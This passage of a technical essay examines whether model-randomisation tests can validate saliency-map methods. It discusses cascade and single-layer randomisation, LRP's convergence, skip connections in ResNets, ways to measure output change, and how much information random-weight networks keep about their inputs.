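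Moving from activations to maps also changes what is summed. The theorem compares totals in which positive and negative contributions cancel, but Binder and colleagues draw their conclusion about sums of absolute scores, where nothing cancels. The total for a set of small activations then grows in proportion to their number. For K = 5, small activations that are all one-fifth as large as the large ones match their expected total when there are five times as many, rather than the twenty-five times as many needed with cancellation. The claim about totals is therefore weaker than the theorem suggests. The claim about brightness per pixel still holds, because the average absolute contribution of a small activation is at most a fifth of a large one's.

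The theorem is also limited to one neuron, while g usually contains several random layers with thousands of neurons. This limit is probably less serious for gradient × input. If we hold fixed which ReLUs in g are active, the derivative of the output with respect to each of φ's activations is a weighted sum of the random weights leaving that activation. These derivatives are independent, with mean 0 and the same variance, so the calculation for one neuron also applies to the whole of g. This is only an approximation, because the random weights also affect which ReLUs are active. Binder and colleagues rely on observation instead and say that their LRP and guided backpropagation maps for whole networks match the prediction.

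### What happens as the cut moves down

How much the trained layers can explain depends on how many remain. When only the classifier at the top is random, φ still turns the image into features that separate fish from churches and suppresses much of the background. Once only the first convolutional layer is still trained, φ responds to almost every edge and patch of colour, most strongly where contrast is high rather than where the objects are. If a map still singled out the fish at that stage, it would be hard to explain by what that layer had learned.

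*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) ran the cascade on VGG-19 for three photographs, resetting each layer to the values of an untrained network. Saliency spread from the relevant objects to other objects and to highly textured regions, and it had mostly vanished after the second convolution. We would expect the spread to textured regions if strong activations dominated the map once the trained classifier no longer favoured one object. The later disappearance shows that a method can lose its visible map even when the network retains some function.

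At full randomisation φ is empty, so the objection that the network retains some of its learned function no longer applies. The theorem's inequality would still hold for bright pixels feeding a random first layer, but any resulting similarity between the maps would come from the image. Hedström and colleagues accept the objection for the earlier steps, and therefore prefer to randomise from the bottom up or to compare maps only after every layer is random.

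*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) ran a cascade on ResNet-34 and scored the maps with several measures, including deletion metrics, which work much like the occlusion test. The scores generally got worse as more layers became random. But even after the last step, when the whole network was random, the maps still did slightly better on the deletion metrics than a map of Gaussian noise. Part of a good deletion score can therefore come from something other than training, which is another reason for caution about the occlusion results.

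### Methods that ignore the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues explain the poor cascade scores of LRP and guided backpropagation differently. They argue that many such methods really do produce maps that are insensitive to the upper layers, because of how they pass relevance backwards.

The clearest case is the z⁺ rule of LRP, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. Each backward step therefore multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix, and long products of such matrices tend towards a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the layers above can change the scale of the map but not its pattern.

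A small example shows how quickly relevance maps with different starting points can converge. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each backward step leaves two-thirds of a neuron's relevance in its own position and moves one-third to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it is split (0.67, 0.33) after one step, (0.56, 0.44) after two and (0.52, 0.48) after three. If it all starts at the second neuron, the split after three steps is (0.48, 0.52). The cosine similarity between the two maps has risen from 0 at the start to 0.997.

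Sixt and colleagues tested this on trained networks without randomising any weights. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the trained layers, and compared the results. For nearly all the modified backpropagation methods, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix.

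Another test compared the saliency map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the methods that converged, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

The class comparison bears on the irrelevance argument. Two class scores of one network share every layer except their final weights, so they are also two functions g on the same φ, and faithful maps for them should be somewhat similar. But the trained network distinguishes cats from spaniels, and the shared layers don't require an SSIM close to 1, since other methods applied to the same network gave much lower values. Some of that difference may come from noise in the other maps, but noise can't explain the z⁺ rule's convergence, which follows from the mathematics.

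This weakens the VGG-16 experiment in particular. Binder and colleagues used the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that gives positive contributions extra weight. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture of rules on VGG-16. Its maps did change under the cascade, but the change looked like local rescaling, in which the upper layers could make a region brighter or dimmer without altering which details stood out within it. The surviving hats and flagsticks could come from function the network retained, from this property of the rule, or from both.

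A method that ignores the upper layers can also score poorly on the cascade test but well on the occlusion test. Sixt and colleagues note that the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, which hides a method's failure to distinguish classes. A map that marks the details the lower layers respond to will often mark the object, and blurring those details will lower the network's confidence. The MSCOCO result only partly addresses this problem, because Binder and colleagues explained just the highest-scoring label in each picture and didn't check whether the map changed for another label.

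Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomised. The unchanged maps late in the original cascade are therefore unreliable evidence. The failure with random upper layers still stands, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it, and retained function has to be considered in that part of the cascade.

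### What the test can still decide

Binder and colleagues accept the idea behind the test, which is that changing a network's parameters should change its predictions and therefore the explanation. They conclude that the similarity score should serve only as a "binary test" of whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not as a way to choose between methods. In the preprint, they had ruled out using the score to choose between two methods only when both pass.

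Even a yes-or-no check needs a rule for what counts as a change. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole z⁺ map but left its pattern unchanged. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and a sign-reversed copy of it, and kept the higher similarity. A check that counted any numerical difference as a change would have passed the method even when only the sign had flipped.

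Binder and colleagues also suggest measuring change only over the input pixels to which φ responds. To find them, they would apply a saliency method to φ's activations and drop every pixel with a score of zero. But the choice of pixels would then depend on the kind of method that the test is supposed to check. Measuring how φ's activations change when each pixel is altered would avoid this circularity, but would require many more runs of the network.

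Researchers still use the cascade to rank methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the shortcomings that Binder and colleagues described, but still compares several methods by how much their maps change when only the last three layers of VGG-16 are re-initialised. Its own methods had the lowest similarities, which it interprets as evidence of an exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights. However, all thirteen convolutional layers kept their trained weights. Lower similarity could therefore mean that a method follows the classifier more closely, or that its map fails to show what those thirteen layers still do.

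## What independent-layer randomisation isolates, and when the output barely changes

In independent-layer randomisation, the experimenter re-draws the weights of one layer, then restores the trained weights before moving to the next. The experimenter can therefore trace a change in the map to a single layer, which a cascade allows only for the top layer. A large effect at one layer also can't hide a large effect at the layer below it.

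Independent-layer randomisation identifies the cause of a change, but not where in the network the change happens. Suppose φ is the part of the network below layer l and g is the part above it, so that f(x) = g(f_l(φ(x))). By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three factors, one each for g, f_l and φ. Re-drawing layer l's weights changes that layer's factor and leaves φ's unchanged. It also changes g's factor, even though g keeps its trained weights, because g's ReLUs switch on or off according to the activations they receive. Those activations now come from a random layer and are unlike those g received in training.

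### Trained layers that no longer do anything useful

When only one layer is randomised, the network can retain more of its function than in a cascade. How much it retains depends heavily on the architecture.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained networks without retraining them. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, even though the other fourteen layers kept their trained weights. Veit and colleagues had expected this, because removing a layer drastically changes the inputs to every later layer.

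Veit and colleagues also tested a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks and a skip connection around each one. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that reduce the resolution of the image, and even then the effect was modest. They explain that a signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of those paths working, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path.

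The same count suggests why gradient maps might change little when one block is randomised. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient reaching the input comes from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, or about 5 to 17 blocks. A path through 5 of the 54 blocks has a 9% chance of including any particular block, and a path through 17 has a 31% chance. If paths of equal length carry similar amounts of gradient, most of the gradient bypasses the randomised block. This estimate ignores the ReLUs above that block, which may switch on or off and alter the gradient on the other paths too.

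Randomising a block isn't quite the same as deleting it, since a random block adds numbers to the signal instead of adding nothing.

### The ResNet-34 logits

Binder and colleagues tested the effect of random weights on ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. Using the same three photographs as in their VGG-16 experiment, they randomised the second convolution in the third block of each of the network's four stages, one convolution at a time. They then plotted the network's logits, the class scores that it converts into probabilities, before and after randomisation. Each plot has 1,000 points, one per class.

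Binder and colleagues report a significant correlation between the logits before and after randomisation. They conclude that the model stays largely the same, so a faithful map should also stay similar. If they are right, a high similarity score in this test may be the correct result.

The evidence is a set of scatter plots for three images, without correlation coefficients. The choice of layers also favours the conclusion, because all four convolutions are in blocks whose skip connection copies its input unchanged. In the first block of a later stage, the skip connection changes the shape of the signal and has its own weights. The first convolution and the final classifier have no skip connection around them.

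### Why part of the output stays fixed

A short derivation shows how a skip connection can preserve the logits. Fleuret's *Residual networks* gives the code for a basic residual block, which passes its input h through a convolution, batch normalisation, a ReLU, a second convolution and another batch normalisation. The block then adds h to the result and applies a last ReLU. If F(h; θ) is everything computed before the addition, with θ the weights to be randomised, the block's output is ReLU(h + F(h; θ)).

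Let g now be everything after the addition, including the last ReLU. Near the image in question, we approximate g for one class by a linear function, g(v) ≈ w·v + b. The logit is then

f̂(x; θ) = w·(h + F(h; θ)) + b = A(x; θ) + B(x),

where A(x; θ) = w·F(h; θ) and B(x) = w·h + b. Randomising θ changes A but not B. If the saliency method is linear, meaning that its map for a sum of functions is the sum of their maps, the map splits in the same way into a part that changes and a part that stays fixed.

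Take a block with input h = (4, 1) and w = (1, 1), and let F be a single linear layer. The trained layer multiplies the first number by 0.2 and the second by 0.6, so F(h) = (0.8, 0.6). A re-draw gives the layer a weight matrix with rows (−0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), so F(h) becomes (−1.1, 1.3). Both entries of h + F(h) are positive before and after the re-draw, so the last ReLU has no effect. Gradient × input, applied to h, gives the following scores.

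| | Logit | Skip connection | Weighted path | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 6.4 | (4, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (4.8, 1.6) |
| Random | 5.2 | (4, 1) | (−0.4, 0.6) | (3.6, 1.6) |

The scores from the weighted path have a cosine similarity of only 0.06, so the method responded fully to the new weights. The skip connection contributes a larger share of each map, which keeps the cosine similarity of the two whole maps at 0.995 and makes the method look insensitive.

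Binder and colleagues observed this pattern in LRP maps of ResNet-34 when they randomised the second convolution of "layer4.2", the last block in the network. They traced relevance back through the skip connection alone, through the weighted path alone, and through both. The relevance from the skip connection stayed practically the same. The relevance from the weighted path changed a lot, but it was the weaker of the two, and the complete map barely changed.

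The skip connection's part stays stable largely because of the algebra. The basic LRP rule divides the relevance of a neuron at the addition, w(h + F), between h and F in proportion to their values, so the skip connection gets wh, which doesn't contain θ. The change in the weighted path is more informative because it shows that the method responded to this convolution's weights. However, the evidence that the weighted path is weaker comes from LRP itself. An experimenter could check this without a saliency method by setting F to zero and measuring how much the logit changes.

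The approximation is most plausible for this last block, which has only a ReLU, an averaging step and a linear classifier above it. The convolution that Binder and colleagues randomised in the first stage has thirteen more blocks above it. New activations can switch many of the ReLUs in those blocks, and then the trained and random networks need different values of w, so B, which contains w, is no longer constant. Binder and colleagues make a similar reservation, saying that the linear approximation has to hold over a sufficient set of changes to the input.

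They suggest leaving out the skip connection's contribution and checking only whether the rest of the map changes. They concede that this has to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer apply universally. It would also test only part of the map that a user sees. They also predict that a method can improve its score on a single-layer test only by becoming less faithful, for example by adding noise or wrongly dropping B. This prediction applies only where B is constant and makes up a large share of the logit.

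### Resetting one layer and measuring accuracy

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, ran what amounts to independent-layer randomisation without saliency maps. They reset one layer or residual block of a trained network, kept the rest unchanged, and measured the test error without retraining. They used two kinds of reset. Re-initialisation restores the layer's random values from before training, and re-randomisation draws new values from the same distribution. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it badly damaged performance. They first called the other layers "ambient", then changed the term to "robust" in the version published in 2022.

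The effect of resetting a layer depended heavily on the type of reset in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST. Re-randomising any layer reduced the network to random guessing. Re-initialising the first layer was also very harmful, but re-initialising any later layer did little harm.

Both resets remove everything the layer learned from the data. Their effects probably differ because training adjusted the other layers around the layer's initial random values. When those values are restored, the next layer can still use what they compute, whereas new random values produce hidden units that no longer match the next layer's weights. Small weight changes don't obviously explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation in this network between a layer's robustness and how far its weights moved during training.

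Re-initialisation is therefore the weaker intervention for a randomisation test. An experimenter can do this by accident, because building the "random" network with the trained network's seed may reproduce the weights that network had before training. If a saliency map stays the same after such a reset, it may be faithful to a network that still works.

For the deeper residual networks, Zhang and colleagues re-initialised one block at a time and averaged the results over all blocks except the first in each stage. The table gives test errors in per cent, with the standard deviation after the ±.

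| Network | CIFAR-10, trained | One block reset | ImageNet, trained | One block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |

Resetting one block of ResNet-152 lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on average. In ResNet-50 the average drop is 3.80 points, and the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some blocks matter much more than others.

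Zhang and colleagues report that residual blocks which withstood re-initialisation also withstood re-randomisation with freshly drawn weights, unlike the final linear classifier. They suggest that the skip connection dominates the signal in those blocks. In another experiment, they tested whether random blocks would protect a network from adversarial attacks. They used a smaller CIFAR-10 network with four stages of four blocks, and a skip connection that copies its input around every block. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.08% to 89.64% with random weights in one block of one stage, and to 88.24% with one random block in each of the four stages.

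These results support the additive account for deep residual networks, but they don't show whether it holds for ResNet-34. When Zhang and colleagues trained smaller networks, such as ResNet-18, on ImageNet, many blocks with an unchanged skip connection became sensitive. ResNet-34 is between these and the deeper networks in the table. The main experiments also left out batch normalisation, which standard versions of ResNet-34 include, although the differences between layers remained pronounced when Zhang and colleagues added it.

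A network can tolerate the loss of any one of several blocks but perform badly without all of them. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust layers at once, the deeper residual networks performed badly. They could reset up to about half of the layers without much loss if they reset only every other block. Independent-layer randomisation can therefore miss a dependence on a group of blocks. If two blocks can compensate for each other's loss, randomising either one leaves the output and a faithful map almost the same, even though the output and the map depend heavily on the pair. A cascade would reveal this dependence by randomising both blocks.

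### How to measure the change in the output

The same randomisation can ruin one network's output and barely change another's, so the experimenter has to measure the output as well as the map. Four measures are easy to compute from the same runs, but each misses some changes.

- **Logit correlation** compares the logits of all classes for one image before and after randomisation. It ignores scale. If one of 1,000 classes has a logit of 10 and the others have 0, the network gives that class a probability of 96%. Shrinking every logit to a tenth leaves the correlation at 1, but the probability falls to 0.3%.
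- **Agreement on the top class** is the share of images for which both networks rank the same class highest. A tiny change can flip two classes that were almost tied, and a large change below the top class goes unnoticed.
- **Accuracy** needs correct labels and can hide disagreement. Two networks can both be right on 70% of images and agree on only 40%.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the output probabilities p_c are spread, as −Σ p_c log p_c. With 1,000 classes it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 6.9 for equal probabilities. It would reveal the shrunken logits, but it doesn't show whether the network is certain about the same class as before.

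Logit correlation has a further weakness, which follows from the architecture rather than from an experiment. Some classes may get high logits for every image and others low ones. The activations h that pass along a skip connection are never negative after a ReLU, so their average over many images isn't zero. A class whose weights align with that average gets a high logit whatever the image shows. The skip connection preserves this offset, so the logits before and after randomisation can correlate across classes even if the network no longer distinguishes between images.

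Suppose each logit is the sum of a class offset and a part specific to the image. Randomisation keeps the offsets and replaces the image-specific parts with unrelated ones of the same size. The expected correlation is then roughly

s_m² / (s_m² + s_d²),

where s_m is the standard deviation of the offsets across classes and s_d is that of the image-specific parts. If the offsets vary twice as much, the correlation is 0.8, although nothing about the individual image has survived.

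To check for this, the experimenter calculates each class's mean logit over a varied set of images, separately for the trained and the randomised network, and subtracts it from that network's logits before computing the correlation. The example below has three classes and two images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Class means | Image 1 after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (7, 2, 0) | (5, 4, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
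| Randomised | (5, 4, 0) | (7, 2, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

For image 1, the raw logits have a correlation of 0.84, and both networks choose the first class. After subtraction the correlation is −1, because the randomised network responds to the difference between the images in exactly the opposite way. Comparing the raw logits or the top classes would not have shown this reversal.

Three photographs are too few to estimate the mean logit for each of 1,000 classes. A rougher check is to correlate the trained network's logits for one photograph with the randomised network's logits for another. If the trained network's logits for the tench correlate almost as well with the randomised network's logits for the golf ball as with its logits for the tench, shared offsets account for most of the correlation.

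Accuracy on a balanced test set is much less vulnerable to this problem. A network whose output depended only on offsets would predict the same class for every image, giving an accuracy of about 0.1% on ImageNet. ResNet-152 with one block reset has an average accuracy of 67.6%, so it can clearly still distinguish images.

A saliency map is supposed to show how the output depends on each part of the image, and none of these measures fully captures that. Two networks can give the same logits for a photograph but respond differently when part of it changes. A closer measure is to cover one region at a time, record how much the class logit changes in each network, and correlate the two lists of changes. Fixed offsets in the logits cancel out of these changes. The result still depends on how the experimenter covers the regions, as it does in the occlusion test.

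### Reading the output and the map together

With both measurements, each randomised layer falls into one of four cases.

| | Map changes | Map barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes** | The method passes, but its original map may still be wrong | Possible insensitivity, once other causes are excluded |
| **Output barely changes** | Noise in the method, or a change in the function that the output measure missed | No evidence for or against the method |

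When both the output and the saliency map change, the method has responded to the randomised weights or to their effects on the layers above. A method that produces random noise would give the same result, so this result supports a method only if its maps are stable when nothing important changes.

A map that stays the same while the output changes is the strongest evidence of insensitivity that independent-layer randomisation can provide. But some changes in the output shouldn't affect the map. If the random layer only adds a constant to a logit, the network may choose another class even though the gradient of every logit stays the same. The covering measure would reveal this, since the response to covering each region would be unchanged.

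The input image can also keep the map similar after randomisation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that methods which multiply by the input carry its structure into the map, and so give similar results whatever the model's parameters. This probably explains why the bird stayed visible in Gupta and Arora's gradient × input maps. Their network, VGG-19, has no skip connections, so re-drawing a layer probably changed its output considerably.

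If neither the output nor the map changes much, a faithful method and an edge detector would give the same result. On the evidence so far, Binder and colleagues' "layer4.2" maps are an example if we look only at the complete map. Separating the weighted path, as they did, can make the comparison informative. Otherwise the experimenter needs to randomise a layer that affects the output more, such as the final classifier in Zhang and colleagues' residual networks, which was not robust to re-randomisation.

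The usual scoring rule is most misleading when the map changes and the output doesn't, because it counts the low similarity as a success. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement of implementation invariance, the changed map is a failure if the two networks compute exactly the same function. Binder and colleagues show in their supplement that using a different similarity score doesn't solve the problem. Among maps that aren't negatively related, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest possible rank correlation and, once the maps have been scaled to the same average square, the largest mean squared difference. It also gives a very low SSIM. For maps centred on zero, the maximum mean squared difference is 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to it in the cascade.

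An experimenter can estimate the noise by making very small changes to the image that don't affect the trained network's output, then comparing the resulting maps. If their similarity is only 0.3, the experimenter can't infer anything about the random layer from a score of 0.3 after randomisation.

Independent-layer randomisation measures, for each layer, how much the output changes and how similar the map stays to the original. Plotting these two numbers against each other is more useful than averaging the map scores. If a saliency method follows the network's function, its maps should stay most similar for the layers whose randomisation affects the output least. If the similarity stays near 0.9 for every layer, whether the network keeps its accuracy or drops to chance, the method is insensitive or the image dominates its maps. If the similarity stays near zero even for layers that hardly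 affect the output, noise is the more likely explanation.

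## What a network with random weights still carries about its input

A saliency method that uses the network's weights can still produce a map like the original after every layer is randomised, partly because the random network carries information about the image. Adebayo and colleagues note that randomly initialised networks give "non-trivial representations" of their inputs. They add that an explanation that ignores the learned weights may still contain some information about the architecture.

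### Input information, learned content and matching outputs

Discussions of random networks often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the network preserves information about its input, that it contains nothing learned from data, and that its outputs resemble the trained network's. For example, shuffling a photograph's pixels in a random order loses no information, because anyone who knows the order can restore the picture, yet the order wasn't learned from data. A random layer is similar, but it usually loses some information about its input.

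A randomised network still contains some of what it learned if the experimenter only shuffles the trained weights or keeps the batch-normalisation variables. Drawing every weight from a fixed distribution removes everything that training put there, but people chose the architecture because it works well on images, and that choice still affects what the network preserves about its input.

### Why the class scores stop matching

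A partly randomised network can still give outputs like the trained network's, as ResNet-34 did because of its skip connections. The output for each class stops resembling the trained network's output for that class when the experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with independent random values and no trained path bypasses that layer. A top-down cascade usually does this at its first step, while every lower layer is still trained.

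The logit for class c is z_c = Σ_j v_cj h_j, where h_j are the activations that reach the output layer and the fresh weights v_cj have mean 0. Over many draws, z_c averages 0 for every class, including the one the trained network ranked highest. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) gives the general version: if a layer's weights and biases are independent with mean 0, each unit's input averages 0 over draws, and the inputs to different units are uncorrelated. The trained logits for an image therefore don't help predict which classes will score high after the re-draw.

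In a single draw, the correlation between the two sets of logits will differ from 0 by chance. With normally distributed weights, its standard deviation is 1/√(C − 1) for C classes, which is 0.03 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 0.33 for the ten classes of MNIST. A correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance for one MNIST image, but for one ImageNet image it would suggest that a trained path had survived.

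The random output layer preserves which images are alike. In the example below, the trained lower layers give similar activations to two photographs of fish and different activations to a photograph of a church. The new random output weights are (−0.5, 0.3) for "fish" and (0.4, −0.2) for "church".

| Photograph | Activations | "Fish" logit | "Church" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish A | (4, 1) | −1.7 | 1.4 |
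| Fish B | (3, 1) | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| Church | (1, 4) | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The two fish still get similar logits, but the labels are now wrong for all three photographs. Another draw of the weights could have produced the right labels by chance. In general, the expected inner product of two images' logits is Cσ² h(x)·h(y), where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. Images with similar activations therefore tend to get similar logits, whichever classes score high.

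The draw has to be independent of the trained weights, which rules out restoring the output layer's initial values.

### What a random layer does to the angle between two inputs

A random output layer preserves similarities between activations. When the lower layers are random too, an exact formula describes what happens to those similarities in a wide layer of ReLU neurons without biases.

Take two inputs x and y with an angle θ between them, measured in radians in the formulas. Each neuron draws its weights w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and outputs max(0, w·x) for one input and max(0, w·y) for the other. When the layer is wide, the average product of these outputs over its neurons is close to

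σ²‖x‖‖y‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

For two copies of the same input, the average is σ²‖x‖²/2. Dividing the first expression by the square root of the product of the two inputs' own averages gives the cosine of the new angle θ′:

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The formula doesn't contain the standard deviation σ, so larger weights scale up the activations but don't change the angle between them. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) traces this family of formulas to Cho and Saul, who named them arc-cosine kernels. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proves that a sufficiently wide layer follows the formula closely with high probability.

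If the inputs are at right angles, θ = π/2, and the formula gives cos θ′ = 1/π = 0.318, an angle of about 71°. The angle shrinks because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the terms of their dot product can't cancel out. Putting 71° back into the formula gives a cosine of (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.494, or about 60°, after the next layer. The table shows the angles for three pairs of inputs through more layers.

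| Angle at the input | After 1 layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 71.4° | 60.4° | 29.4° | 4.8° |
| 45° | 40.9° | 37.6° | 23.2° | 4.7° |
| 10° | 9.8° | 9.6° | 8.4° | 3.5° |

Because θ′ always increases with θ, a pair of photographs that starts out more alike than another pair is still more alike after any number of layers. But the differences shrink. After 100 layers, the angles of pairs that began at 90° and 45° differ by only about 0.2°. Small angles shrink slowly, by roughly θ²/(3π) per layer, so a moderately deep random network keeps fine distinctions quite well.

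The same theory covers recovery of the input. When a neuron is active, its output equals w·x, which gives a linear equation in the elements of x. About half the neurons in a random layer are active for any given input. A layer that applies 64 filters to a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image therefore gives about 32 equations for 27 unknowns, which is usually enough for someone who knows the weights to solve for the patch. Giryes and colleagues show that an approximate recovery can need fewer neurons if the inputs vary in only a few ways, as natural images tend to. The error in their result falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons.

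None of this depends on class labels. If a photograph of a fish makes the same angle with a photograph of another fish as with one of a church, a wide random layer shrinks both angles equally. Training can change the two angles by different amounts. Yet Giryes and colleagues measured 30,000 angles between images in a trained 19-layer ImageNet network and found that it kept much of the geometry of a random network. Angles that started below 45° had typically shrunk to about 0.66 of their original size after eight layers and 0.44 after sixteen, close to what they had predicted for random weights.

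### How depth and weight scale limit the signal

The angle formula assumes that there are no biases. With biases or another activation function, the scale of the weights matters as well. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens in wide, fully connected random networks. They draw the weights of a layer with N inputs with variance σ_w²/N and the biases with variance σ_b². The squared distance between two very similar inputs is then multiplied at each layer by

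χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q* is the mean squared input to a neuron once the signal has settled, and z is a standard normal variable.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime, where the activations for any two inputs become more alike with depth until they are practically the same for every image. If χ₁ is above 1, it is in the chaotic regime, where the activations for similar inputs move apart, so two almost identical photographs can end up with activations as different as those of two unrelated ones. Different images still produce different activations, but the similarity of the activations no longer indicates how similar the images are.

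These changes take several layers. Poole and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer and tanh activations, which squash each value to between −1 and 1. The size of the signal often settled within four layers, while the correlation between two inputs took about twenty layers to settle.

Schoenholz and colleagues turned this into a depth scale. In the ordered regime, the difference between two inputs' correlation and its final value of 1 shrinks roughly as e^(−ℓ/ξ) after ℓ layers, with ξ = −1/ln χ₁. For χ₁ = 0.9, ξ is 9.5 layers, and 12% of the difference remains after twenty layers. For χ₁ = 0.5, only 0.1% remains after ten. At the boundary between the regimes, called the edge of chaos, χ₁ equals 1 and the depth scale becomes infinite. They trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training worked only when the depth wasn't much greater than this scale. If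 a network trained successfully, its initial random weights therefore probably preserved a good deal of information about the input up to the top layer.

A network whose weights are re-drawn from an arbitrary distribution may keep little information about its input. For ReLUs, half the slopes are 1 and half are 0, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2, and the edge of chaos is at σ_w² = 2, a common choice for initialisation. In a hidden layer with 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of 0.01 that Adebayo and colleagues used would give σ_w² = 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 and χ₁ = 0.05. Without biases, only the size of the activations would shrink, and the angles would follow the formula above. Random biases would soon outweigh the signal from the image. Each layer would then multiply the squared distance between two similar inputs by about χ₁, so three layers would reduce it to about 0.01% of its original value. Two experimenters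 who both report full randomisation may therefore have tested networks that keep very different amounts of information about the input.

These results apply to infinitely wide layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated the correction for finite widths. In a tanh network with 64 units per layer, set at the edge of chaos predicted by the infinite-width theory, the squared distance between two similar inputs typically shrinks by a factor of about 14 over 100 layers. Random differences between neurons also disturb the order of similarities, which the angle formula preserves exactly.

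To measure the blurring, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs through a network and checked how well each pair's similarity at the output predicted its similarity at the input. For tanh networks with suitably small signals, the output similarity carried about ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits per pair about the input similarity, where N is the width and L the depth. With 40 layers, that is 2.0 bits at a width of 512 and 0.8 bits at a width of 64. ReLU networks passed on fewer bits than tanh networks, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6, because all inputs still grow more alike at their edge of chaos. The networks had no convolutions or skip connections, so the numbers don't apply directly to the image classifiers in saliency experiments.

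### Random features and the deep image prior

One can test whether random layers keep useful information by freezing them and training only a linear classifier on their activations. Adebayo and colleagues cite *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) as evidence that randomly initialised models are a strong starting point for classification. *ZeroRF* (2023), a paper on 3D scene reconstruction, reports, citing earlier work, that a linear classifier on random convolutional features can do much better than chance.

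In these experiments, everything the system learns about the classes is in the linear classifier. In the fish and church example, the activations were (4, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 4). A classifier trained on them could get all three photographs right by comparing the two numbers, while the random output weights got all three wrong. High accuracy from a trained classifier therefore shows that random features keep differences between classes, but not that a wholly random network favours the right class. By symmetry, a wholly random network's accuracy on ImageNet averages 0.1% over random draws of the weights.

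Adebayo and colleagues also cite the deep image prior. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) repaired damaged photographs without a training set. It gave a convolutional network with random weights a fixed input of random noise, then adjusted the network's two million weights to make its output resemble the damaged photograph. The network could eventually reproduce the damage too, but it fitted the natural parts of the picture first, so stopping early gave a cleaner image than the damaged photograph. This is evidence about what a convolutional network fits first, rather than about what random weights keep of their input.

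On nine colour images with added noise, the basic method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.22 decibels, where higher is better. Averaging the outputs over the last iterations and over two runs raised this to 31.00. Two standard methods that also need no training reached 31.42 and 30.26. On one standard collection of small images enlarged fourfold, the method scored 29.90 decibels, against 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many images.

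Ulyanov and colleagues conclude that the network's structure captures many low-level statistics of images before any learning. To test this, they trained the network to reproduce a natural image, the same image with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. It fitted the natural image much faster than the other two. In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) attribute this to the network fitting low frequencies first, so stopping early acts like a filter that removes fine detail.

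This result shows that a convolutional architecture favours some images over others without any training data, so a network can carry assumptions about images before it has learned anything. It can't show how much a random classifier's activations preserve about a picture, because the photograph is never the network's input and the weights are random only at the start. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) mentions that statistics of the filter responses in random convolutional networks work well for transferring the style of one picture to another, which is a more direct sign that random activations keep visual structure.

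### How much of its input a layer lets through

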